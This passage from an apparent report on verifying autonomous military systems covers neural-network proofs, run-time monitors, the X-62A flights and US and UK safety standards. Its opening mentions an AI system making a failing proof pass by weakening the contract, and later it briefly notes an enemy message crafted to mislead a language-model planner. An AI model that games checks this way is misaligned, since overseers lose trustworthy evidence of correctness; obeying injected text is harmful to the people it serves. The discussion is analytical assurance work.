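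An AI system that is allowed to change both the code and the contract could make a failing proof succeed by weakening the contract. Tahat and colleagues guard against bad contracts by comparing them with a trusted one, as well as running the verifier. A new weapon may have no trusted contract, so somebody has to read its first contract carefully and try it on cases with known answers.

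## What happens to each method when behaviour is learned or planned during the mission?

Programmers wrote out everything that SHOLIS, CompCert and seL4 do. A patrol boat's classifier learns from examples instead, and its planner makes plans at sea that nobody has seen before. Engineers can still read, test and prove things about such software, but each method covers less of the behaviour that matters.

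### What is left to read

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in the most common kind of network, outputs zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The program that runs the network may be 30 lines long and free of faults, but it will run a network that confuses trawlers with warships just as it runs one that tells them apart.

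Reading therefore fails before the other methods do. At Fagan's pace, somebody could read out the 13,000 weights of a small network in about 87 hours, but would learn almost nothing, because no weight means anything by itself. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered it impossible to reason about large networks by hand.

Reviewers can still inspect much of what surrounds the network. They can check whether the training pictures include a wooden boat at dusk, and whether the radar reports distances in metres if the network learned from metres. They can also read the training objective. If it penalises a missed warship ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the network will probably label many trawlers as warships, and someone should ask whether the navy wants that. The code that uses the network's output is ordinary code, so reviewers can establish by reading it what the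 boat does when the classifier's score is only 0.6.

A planner built from explicit rules is easier to read than a neural network. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between them as a compromise, because rule-based software is often more transparent and simpler to verify, while learned software typically handles large problems better.

### Following a range of inputs through a network

Proof does better than reading here, because a network is a mathematical formula and a computer can calculate what it does to a whole range of inputs. Suppose a tiny network decides how urgently a patrol boat should turn away from another vessel. Its inputs are the vessel's closeness *c*, from 0 at the edge of radar range to 1 alongside, and its closing speed *s*, from 0 to 1. Training has produced two units and an output:

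- A = *c* + *s* − 1, or zero if that is negative
- B = *c* − *s*, or zero if that is negative
- urgency = 2A + B

The boat turns if the urgency is above 0.5. Engineers want to prove that it always turns when *c* is between 0.8 and 1 and *s* is between 0.5 and 1.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *c* + *s* − 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| A | 0.3 | 1 |
| *c* − *s* | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Urgency (2A + B) | 0.6 | 2.5 |

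The urgency is never below 0.6, so the boat always turns. Five lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many combinations of closeness and speed.

Now suppose that the rudder routine accepts no urgency above 2.3. The table's upper bound of 2.5 doesn't show whether the urgency can exceed this limit, because A reaches 1 only when *s* is 1 and B reaches 0.5 only when *s* is 0.5, so they can't both be at their maximum. A verification tool can find tighter bounds by splitting the range of *s*. If *s* is at most 0.75, A is at most 0.75 and the urgency is at most 2. If *s* is at least 0.75, B is at most 0.25 and the urgency is at most 2.25. Both bounds are below 2.3, so the urgency never exceeds the limit.

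Splitting is also why large networks take so much computation to verify. Tools often split on whether a unit's total is positive or negative, because the unit follows a simple linear formula in each case. A network of 300 units could then require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz's team at Stanford verified networks of that size in 2017. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for onboard computers, and were considering replacing it with 45 networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network uses the distance between two aircraft, and their directions and speeds, to score five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million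 simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between those simulated.

The team's tool delayed splitting for as long as possible. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the remaining ranges determined how all the others would behave. The tool proved that 42 networks never advise carrying on in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on four others.

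One requirement was that the advice to carry on should never score worst when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may have been right, but a team that finds violations in 35 networks has a strong incentive to decide that the requirement was wrong. The tool also rounded numbers in its calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results.

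The same networks now appear in an annual competition, where tools have 116 seconds for each of 186 problems about them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems.

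Success on 94% of the problems is impressive, but the entrants voted on which sets to include in the main track. The competition had 18 problems about a network with 138 million weights. Each concerned small changes to a single picture, so solving them would not verify the network in general.

Some verdicts were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool gave one such verdict, but two established tools gave 94 and 58. A navy should therefore not rely on a single tool's verdict that a network is safe. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4.

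### Why a stable label is not a correct one

Most of the competition's image problems concern robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture do not alter the network's label. Each colour value in a picture is a whole number from 0 to 255. One network labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and for 66% a tool also proved that changing every value by up to two would not make the label wrong. Another network, trained to withstand changes of eight, labelled only 57.2% of the pictures correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%. This is a large loss of accuracy for an easy task, since these networks only sort tiny pictures into ten classes.

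A person can hardly see a change of two steps in pixel values that run to 255, and fog, spray and low sun change a picture far more. Another set of problems covers camera movement, but some of the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a camera on a patrol boat may move by metres as the boat rolls.

Robustness is also little evidence that a network's labels are right. A network that labels every picture "car" is perfectly robust. To prove that a network recognises ambulances, engineers would have to describe every picture of an ambulance, including one seen from behind in the rain, as ranges of colour values. Nobody can do this, which is why engineers train networks instead. Even accuracy on real pictures may not carry over to a new place. One of the competition's networks recognised 96.5% of German traffic signs but only 81.5% of Chinese signs of the same kinds.

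Engineers can get a little closer to the real requirement by adding a second network that generates images. In one set of problems, it generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, using five numbers that represent the distance and the surroundings. A tool then checks whether the first network estimates the distance correctly for every value of those numbers within a given range. The result describes vehicles instead of pixels, but it covers only the views that the second network can generate.

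If a network continues to learn during a mission, each update changes its weights, and a proof about the old weights no longer applies. A boat with a small network could repeat the proof on board before adopting an update. With a larger network, freezing the weights before the boat leaves harbour is more sensible.

### Checking the part that decides

Engineers can often separate decision-making software from the software that perceives and steers. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster, 2013) proposes model checking the decision-making part, called a rational agent, separately from the physical world.

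The agent is a program with goals, plans and "beliefs", which are stored statements such as "the area is empty". Other software sends it yes-or-no alerts instead of exact sensor readings, for example when a distance falls below a threshold. The model checker runs the agent's program and, wherever an alert might arrive, explores what happens with and without it. Ten possible alerts give 1,024 combinations at each step, which is manageable, and nobody has to model the sea or the radar.

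Researchers tried formal verification on an agent that controls a satellite. No one can prove that a satellite will always stay on its path, because a broken fuel line may push it off. But the researchers could prove that if the agent believes the satellite has left its path, the agent will form an intention to return it. Some proofs failed and revealed faults. In one case, the agent received an order to move the satellite while recovering from a leak, and tried to send it to two places at once.

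Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated three rules of the air into formulas for an uncrewed aircraft. One requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on, and another requires left turns near an aerodrome unless air traffic control says otherwise. The agent followed both rules, but a programmer has to decide what it should do when both seem to apply. They found that such checks can also expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

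A successful check proves that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to something bad. The proof holds whether or not those beliefs are true, so the agent may still sink a trawler that the classifier has recorded as a warship. The researchers consider it most important to rule out deliberate danger. That helps when investigating what went wrong, but misperception seems a much more likely cause of harm, and a mistaken attack would harm the trawler's crew as much as a deliberate one.

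The researchers also acknowledge that they did not deal in detail with agents that learn or make new plans. Work on proof for robots still mostly concerns software that does neither. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* and found 130 that used model checking but only 31 that treated a learned component of any kind.

### Orders that can combine in only a few ways

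A mission language can make plans easier to check by restricting how orders may follow one another. For example, it might require every order given to a boat to end in success, in failure, or because the boat is about to break a limit, such as by leaving its permitted area. The mission would have to state what happens next in each case, and could only move forward to a later order.

| Order | After success | After failure | If about to break a limit |
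|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sail to the strait | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Search for an unknown vessel | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Follow it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Return to harbour | End | Stop and call for help | Stop and call for help |

This mission can unfold in 21 ways, and an officer could rehearse all of them before launch. The boat can never go back to an earlier order, so the mission must end if each order has a time limit. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the mission, but the table has only three entries per order, so a computer can still check it almost instantly.

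This also helps with plans that software composes at sea. Checking one finished plan is much easier than proving that a complicated planner will always produce an acceptable one. Engineers can therefore leave the planner unverified and prove that a small checking program rejects every plan that breaks the rules. The boat then needs an acceptable plan to fall back on if the checker rejects all the new ones.

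The check covers the order of events but not how well the boat carries out each one. The "follow it" step may still depend on a learned classifier, so the boat may follow the wrong vessel even in a mission that passes the check.

### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance, which kept DARPA's Little Bird helicopter inside its permitted area, goes further and lets engineers leave the controller itself unverified. Suppose a learned controller steers a patrol boat that must stay 50 metres from a stationary vessel ahead. The boat travels at up to 10 metres a second and needs 100 metres to stop from that speed. Twice a second, the software goes through these steps:

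1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates what would happen if the boat obeyed for half a second and then braked as hard as possible.
3. If the boat would still stop at least 50 metres away, the monitor passes on the command.
4. Otherwise, it ignores the command and brakes.

At full speed, the boat covers five metres in half a second, so the monitor has to brake by the time the vessel is 155 metres away. If the radar can be wrong by 10 metres, that distance becomes 165 metres.

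The proof works like the one for the loop that found the nearest vessel. The invariant is that braking now would keep the boat at least 50 metres away. If this is true at one check and the monitor passes on the command, step 3 ensures that it is still true at the next. If the monitor brakes instead, the boat stops in time. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses commands, so it holds for any controller, including one that changes its own weights during the mission.

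F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system of this kind since 2014 to stop them from flying into the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the climb would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out or become disoriented. The system works the same way whatever causes the dive, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

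Its designers ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding the ground. This order makes sense because a false alarm could be dangerous during a dogfight, and a pilot might switch off a system that keeps interfering.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In 2023, one of them fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot (InternetUA, 2026, *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*). In May 2024, the aircraft carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*),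 with a T-38 training jet as the target (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

*U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aircraft as following AI commands within limits that its users set. InternetUA notes that pilots also stay aboard and are responsible for safety. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 converted for such tests, with a person supervising. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned controllers can fly a fighter while automatic limits and people keep it safe. They are weaker evidence about an aircraft with nobody aboard, where the automatic limits would have to do everything the pilots were ready to do.

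Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded and no attempt failed, they would support only the claim, at 99% confidence, that fewer than about one in six would fail. The fights so far have mostly been at close range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

### What has to be proved of the monitor

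The monitor is a smaller program to verify than the learned controller, but the proof still depends on several conditions. The monitor must act early enough, which requires reliable figures for how quickly the boat can stop in a heavy sea and with damaged engines. The learned controller must not be able to corrupt the monitor or use up its processor time, and a kernel such as seL4 can enforce this. The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. If it relies on the same faulty radar as the controller, neither will detect a wooden boat that the radar misses.

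The fallback action must also be safe in the place where the system operates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and at a higher threshold it halts and waits for people to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operator, so that nobody can override the protection by mistake. Halting makes sense in a building whose owner controls who comes in, but a patrol boat that halts and ignores its operator in a contested strait may be captured.

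In another example, a delivery drone must land where it is whenever it loses its radio link. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) points out that the drone may land on a delivery robot passing below. The risk is greater in a city, where concrete buildings block the signal more often. Designers could reduce the risk by having the drone land only on roofs, away from the robots.

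Monitors can check assumptions as well as limits. In a project to capture space debris with a robotic arm, engineers turned the requirements into monitors, which detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. According to Farrell and colleagues, tests on real hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

Some harms have no simple limit to monitor. An aircraft can calculate its height above the ground from its position and a map, without using the network that flies it, but there is no similar measurement for whether a vessel is a trawler. A monitor can enforce a permitted area, a time limit, a maximum number of shots and a fresh authorisation from an operator. These rules limit how much damage a mistaken classifier can do, and every armed boat should have them. But they would not stop an attack on a trawler inside the area if an operator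 had approved it as a target because of the classifier's label.

Engineers could add a second classifier and let the boat fire only if both agree. This would prevent some mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same difficult inputs, and two classifiers that learned from similar pictures may well do the same. Holding fire is also not always safe, since a missile boat may be about to attack a ship with people on board.

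### Several vehicles acting together

Proofs about single vehicles, like proofs about separate components, do not automatically add up to a proof about the group. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice one aircraft receives, but not that two aircraft following such advice will miss each other, which also depends on how both move after each turn.

Individually safe actions can also interfere with each other. Suppose patrol boats sail in a column, 60 metres apart at 10 metres a second, and each has a monitor proved correct on the assumption that the boat ahead keeps its speed. The first boat meets a fishing net and brakes. If the second boat takes two seconds to notice and then brakes equally hard, it stops 40 metres behind the first and breaks the 50-metre rule, although both monitors worked as proved. A spacing of 70 metres would be just enough, but somebody has to realise that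 one boat's emergency stop violates the assumption behind another boat's proof.

Groups also have far more states to search than single vehicles. Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoid searching them all by checking each agent alone and combining the results. In their example, one robot searches for earthquake survivors and another lifts the rubble off them. They proved that if the lifter receives a message about a trapped person, it will eventually believe that the person is free. The proof also assumes that whenever the lifter sets out to free somebody, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. Proving that the two robots cooperate requires assuming a reliable radio link as well, which an enemy can jam.

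Identical software makes some coordination easier, because every boat will apply the same rule when two meet. It also means a picture that fools one boat's classifier will probably fool them all.

### Language models as planners

A language model could take an order in ordinary English, such as "find out what that vessel is doing, but don't provoke it", and turn it into a plan. No rule-based planner can interpret such an order nearly as well. But the model is a neural network with billions of weights, far larger than any network in the verification competition, and its input is text of almost any length.

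One set of competition problems involves language, and it shows how far proof currently is from covering a planner. A language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies it, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools prove properties of the small network for ranges of those 30 numbers, but prove nothing about the language model that produced them. A rephrased sentence with the same meaning may produce numbers outside those ranges.

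Testing is also difficult because a slight change in wording can produce a different plan, and the supplier may update the model. An enemy can write text for the model to read, such as a radio message that looks like a new order.

A more promising design lets the language model propose plans but not carry them out. The model writes each plan in a restricted mission language, a verified program checks it, and a monitor enforces limits while the boat follows it. The operator can also read the plan before approving it. The automatic checks would catch a plan to leave the permitted area but not a valid plan based on a misunderstanding of "don't provoke it", which the operator would need to notice.

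The reliability of such models became part of a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day prove vital to national defence, but argued that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses of its product to allow. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

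The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide, not about how often the models fail. Amodei's statement gave no failure rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured one for a task as open-ended as choosing targets. His conclusion was still reasonable, because without a proof or a measured failure rate, whoever wants to give the model control of a weapon should have to show that it is reliable enough.

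### How far can performance in the field replace proof?

If nobody can specify what an ambulance looks like, perhaps people should judge a learned system by its record, as they judge pilots and medicines. People judge pilots without proving anything about their brains, and doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked. A field record covers the sensors, the classifier and the sea together, without requiring a model of any of them. It can also reveal that a system works as its designers intended but doesn't do what its users wanted.

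Bakirtzis and colleagues give the best version of this argument. They propose certifying a system for particular combinations of use and context, then widening or narrowing the list as evidence comes in, much as American regulators first approve a drug for limited uses. Developers start in the laboratory, then put the system into difficult real situations, under close control, to find out where it fails. They deploy it more widely only after that, and gradually relax the monitoring. A navy might first let its boats follow vessels by day in home waters, and add night patrols a year later. Developers still use formal models to choose what to test, and they update the models with the results.

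This is a good way to introduce a boat that patrols and reports, but it works much less well for one that chooses targets. Unlike a disease in a drug trial, an enemy will study the boats and may change its behaviour to mislead the people evaluating them. Unlike the boats, pilots can explain what they saw and do not all share the same weaknesses. A boat may also patrol faultlessly for years in peacetime without ever having to tell a warship from a trawler under fire.

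A record is also only as reliable as the reports it is based on. When a drug harms a patient, a doctor can usually examine the patient. But if an autonomous boat sinks a vessel at night in a contested strait, nobody may ever find out what the vessel was, and the navy may record the attack as a success.

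## What do armed forces require, and how far is it done?

Armed forces must decide whether to trust a weapon before it has a long field record, so they set rules about the evidence a project must produce. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War (DoW) since 2025, publishes most of its rules. The main ones are a directive on autonomous weapons, a standard for system safety and, since September 2026, an instruction that covers code written by AI. None of the three explicitly requires a formal proof.

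### The directive on autonomous weapons

DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover an unarmed patrol boat, even if the boat is fully autonomous.

Weapons that the directive covers must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not name a method for this analysis, but a model checker can search for such behaviour. The directive already defines a term suited to that approach, a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. If a software change alters the matrix, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may require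 new tests of the whole weapon.

Engineers could write out the matrix for the invented boat on one page, and the repair that erases the boat's stored speed would visibly change that matrix. Nobody could write out a useful matrix for a large neural network, so the rule is hardest to apply to learned software, where surprises are particularly likely.

The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Scharre (2023) points out that the previous version said "ensure", and calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure this. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, or what failure rate the tests must rule out. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per 100 hours takes a hundredth of the testing needed for less than one per 10,000 hours.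 The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon cannot comply simply by never firing.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against objects such as incoming drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that are exempt or receive a waiver must still be tested.

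The directive also calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly to correct unintended behaviour. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially. For smaller changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. This check is a sensible minimum, but it is much easier than showing that the new version fails as rarely as the old one.

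### How the safety standard ranks software

The directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E for safety engineering. DoD's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of that standard, links the amount of work to the level of risk. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they combine severity with how much control the software has, because according to the standard, the probability of software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data.

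The result is a criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can reliably intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
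| Redundant: several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4, a project must run safety-specific tests. At index 3, the tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. MIL-STD-882E's table of tasks doesn't specify how to analyse the code, so a project could have people read it, run a static analyser or use formal proof. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the services' software safety authorities, helps projects put the standard's requirements into practice.

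Software that chooses targets and fires by itself has an index of 1. Adding independent safeguards can raise the index to 2 or 3, which requires less analysis, so the standard gives engineers a reason to put a monitor around a complicated controller. This is reasonable as long as the monitor gets the analysis that the controller no longer receives. The safeguards must also cover the hazard in question. For example, a monitor that enforces a permitted area does not protect against a classifier's mistakes.

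The ranking depends heavily on what people assume about the operator. Suppose the classifier labels vessels and a person decides whether to fire. One engineer may call the classifier influential, which gives an index of 3 and requires no analysis of its code. Another may argue that the operator has only seconds and no other source of information, so the classifier effectively makes the decision. That would put the index at 1. The second engineer can point to the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, whose operator accepted the system's wrong identification.

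Even index 1 requires little that helps with a learned classifier, because analysing code reveals almost nothing about what a network's weights will do. Analysing the requirements may help more, since it should at least prompt somebody to ask which vessels the network must recognise and in what weather.

The standard also ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. Engineers should eliminate it if possible. Otherwise, they should change the design, add a protective device or add a warning, in that order of preference. Procedures and training come last, and projects should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. The RAF did this with the Chinook, relying on an instruction to pilots not to switch to the backup in flight. The physical button that the US Navy added to its drone boats ranks higher because it is a protective device.

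When older software becomes part of a larger system, the standard recommends reassessing how much control the software has, including at its interfaces. A navy that puts one company's autonomy software on another company's boat should therefore not copy the old ranking without reassessing it.

A weapon can also comply with the standard even if nobody has analysed its most critical code. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, engineers must record a "high" risk, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before anyone accepts a high risk. Accepting it can be justified in war, when the alternative may be to send a crew into danger.

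The standard is also becoming outdated. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) updates the 2012 text. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the Pentagon procurement guide AcqNotes, states that projects must assess hazards from autonomy, AI and autonomous weapons. But in a presentation on revising the standard, DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps, and described plans for a new edition in stages.

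### The civil comparison

Civil aviation rules are more specific. DO-178C assigns each program a level according to how badly its failure could affect the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
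| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. The objectives also require engineers to trace requirements to the code and back, which helps them find code that no requirement calls for. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement, so the standard fits learned software badly.

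DO-178C came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement lets companies use proof instead of some reviews and tests but doesn't require it. Airbus made this kind of substitution when it replaced unit tests with proofs. A company that uses proof must use a sound method, justify its assumptions, and still test the software on the computer that will run it.

The biggest difference between civil aviation rules and the military standard is who makes the final decision. An airliner's manufacturer has to satisfy an outside regulator, whereas a military programme can accept a known risk within its own chain of command. Armed forces have a good reason to want that freedom, because delay can also lead to deaths. But they then need reviewers who are independent of the programme and have enough time to examine the risks it proposes to accept.

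### Britain's experiment with compulsory proof

Britain once required formal methods. In 1991 its Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers of safety-critical software to write a formal specification, argue mathematically that the software met it, and use static analysis and testing. Praxis developed SHOLIS, the helicopter landing system, under this standard.

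Many suppliers objected that the tools were immature and that too few engineers knew the mathematics. A 1997 revision extended the standard to less critical software, but gave suppliers more freedom to justify lighter methods for that software. In 2004 the ministry moved to a new edition of a general safety standard, 00-56, which set goals instead of prescribing techniques.

Under the new approach, a supplier had to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence could still be a proof, but it could also be test results or years of experience with the same product. It had to be stronger where the risk was greater.

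The ministry made the change because it wanted to buy more off-the-shelf equipment and rely on civil standards where it could, and a fixed list of methods excluded good products that companies had developed differently. Safety engineers had also complained that nobody had shown the prescribed methods achieved the expected failure rates. That criticism was fair, and it applies equally to DO-178C's objectives and the American criticality index.

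Still, the proof requirement that the ministry gave up was valuable because it was easy to check. A safety case depends on a reader who can recognise a weak argument and has the authority to reject it. The Chinook's reviewers at Boscombe Down recognised the weakness in its software but lacked that authority. SHOLIS also suggests that proof cost less than many suppliers feared, at least for a small system and an expert company.

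The 2014 version of 00-55 covers the safety of software and other programmable parts of defence systems, and lets suppliers work to civil standards such as DO-178C. In November 2024 the ministry issued separate rules for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They require projects to assess the risks of using AI and manage them throughout a system's life, and make named senior people responsible, but they don't bring back the general requirement for proof. The old complaint about a shortage of mathematicians is much weaker than it was in 1991 because AI can now write proofs, so the ministry could reasonably reconsider requiring proof for small, critical components such as monitors.

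### Code written by AI

The Pentagon's newest rules took effect on September 8, 2026. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or Instruction 8430.01, encourages teams to use AI to write software but classes the resulting code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for it. At a minimum, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions.

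A person or a tool must also review AI-generated code for security flaws, logical errors, subtle bugs and effects on safety before it enters a program. AI-generated tests must get the same review, since the same error about a requirement may appear in both the code and the test. Teams must record which models and versions they used, so that if a model turns out to make a particular mistake, they can find the other code it generated.

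The instruction doesn't define how carefully the human has to read, so approving after a glance seems to count as much as a full inspection. Reviewers in He and colleagues' study increasingly approved changes without comment. Signing off that way would identify who was responsible without finding any faults.

Compulsory human review is more manageable when it is limited to critical functions. Suppose AI writes a million lines of code for a boat and 5% of them are critical. At Fagan's pace, a team of four would need about 2,900 person-hours to inspect those 50,000 lines, compared with 58,700 for the whole program. This gives projects a strong incentive to keep critical functions small and separate, which also makes them easier to prove correct, but it also encourages projects to classify as few functions as possible as critical.

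An AI system might deliver code with a machine-checked proof. If the code changed a critical function, a human would still have to approve it, and should spend most of the review on the specification, because the proof checker cannot show whether the specification is right.

The instruction lists kinds of evidence that the services must produce, including static analysis, tests with random or malformed inputs, attempts to break in, and security code reviews, but the list does not include proof. The instruction excludes software developed with research and prototype funding until that software moves into procurement or operational use. Some experimental autonomous vehicles may therefore carry AI-written code that the rules do not yet cover.

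### The argument about speed

The Pentagon has a good case for updating software quickly. The instruction describes software as "never done" and calls for teams to release working versions often, learn from users and adapt as threats change. Teams should run tests and security checks with every code change instead of leaving them until a final review. They then find a fault while the programmer still remembers the change that caused it, and the next team to change the code can rerun the same tests.

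The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows the harm that delay can do. The corrected software existed nine days before the attack but reached the battery a day after it. An enemy who finds a weakness in a fleet of boats will also keep exploiting it until the navy changes the software.

Auditors have criticised the Pentagon for adopting this way of working too slowly. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the department's policies for testing weapons did not fully reflect the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early and test repeatedly, using digital models and feedback from users. GAO asked for better and more frequent testing, so its report does not support cutting tests to save time.

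Critics of the faster approach worry about what the frequent tests will leave out. Short automated tests would not have found the Patriot's clock error, and even thousands of them will not establish how often a boat fails in a storm if none are run in a storm. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that when testers cannot see the inner workings of software and AI components, they will not know how those components perform in untested scenarios. It also warns that test data may be unrealistic or inadequate, and that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are still immature.

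The guidebook nevertheless recommends iterative testing, in which engineers break the mission and the system into parts, test them repeatedly, combine the evidence and keep checking whether the system deserves trust. This is a good way to organise the work, but results for separate parts do not necessarily hold for the whole.

The new instruction keeps some safeguards against this. Operational tests must still be held in realistic mission environments, and the government must run its own periodic cyber tests. Operational testers are to accept automated results as evidence, but only if the tests resemble real operations closely enough. Someone independent has to judge whether they do, which takes expertise and time.

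### Fewer people to check

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said a review had found duplicated and non-essential work, and it expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee, called the decision reckless.

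The office may duplicate some of the work of the services' own test organisations, but those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and a second opinion is useful because it repeats some of the work. The rules also give the smaller office a lot to do. Under Directive 3000.09, it is expected to oversee test standards for autonomous weapons and judge whether weapons under its oversight have met them, taking enemy action into account. Under Instruction 8430.01, testers should also plan early, observe development and fit their evaluations into continuous releases.

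If 50 programmes each released new software every week, 46 people would face 2,600 releases a year, or more than one per person per week. Automated tools could handle many of them, and minor changes may need no attention from the office. But a test script cannot judge whether a simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

A separate office promotes what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the department originally expected this approach to speed up adoption, since people are quicker to use a system they trust. A new strategy in January 2026 gave priority to speed and called for an "AI first" force. It also required models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

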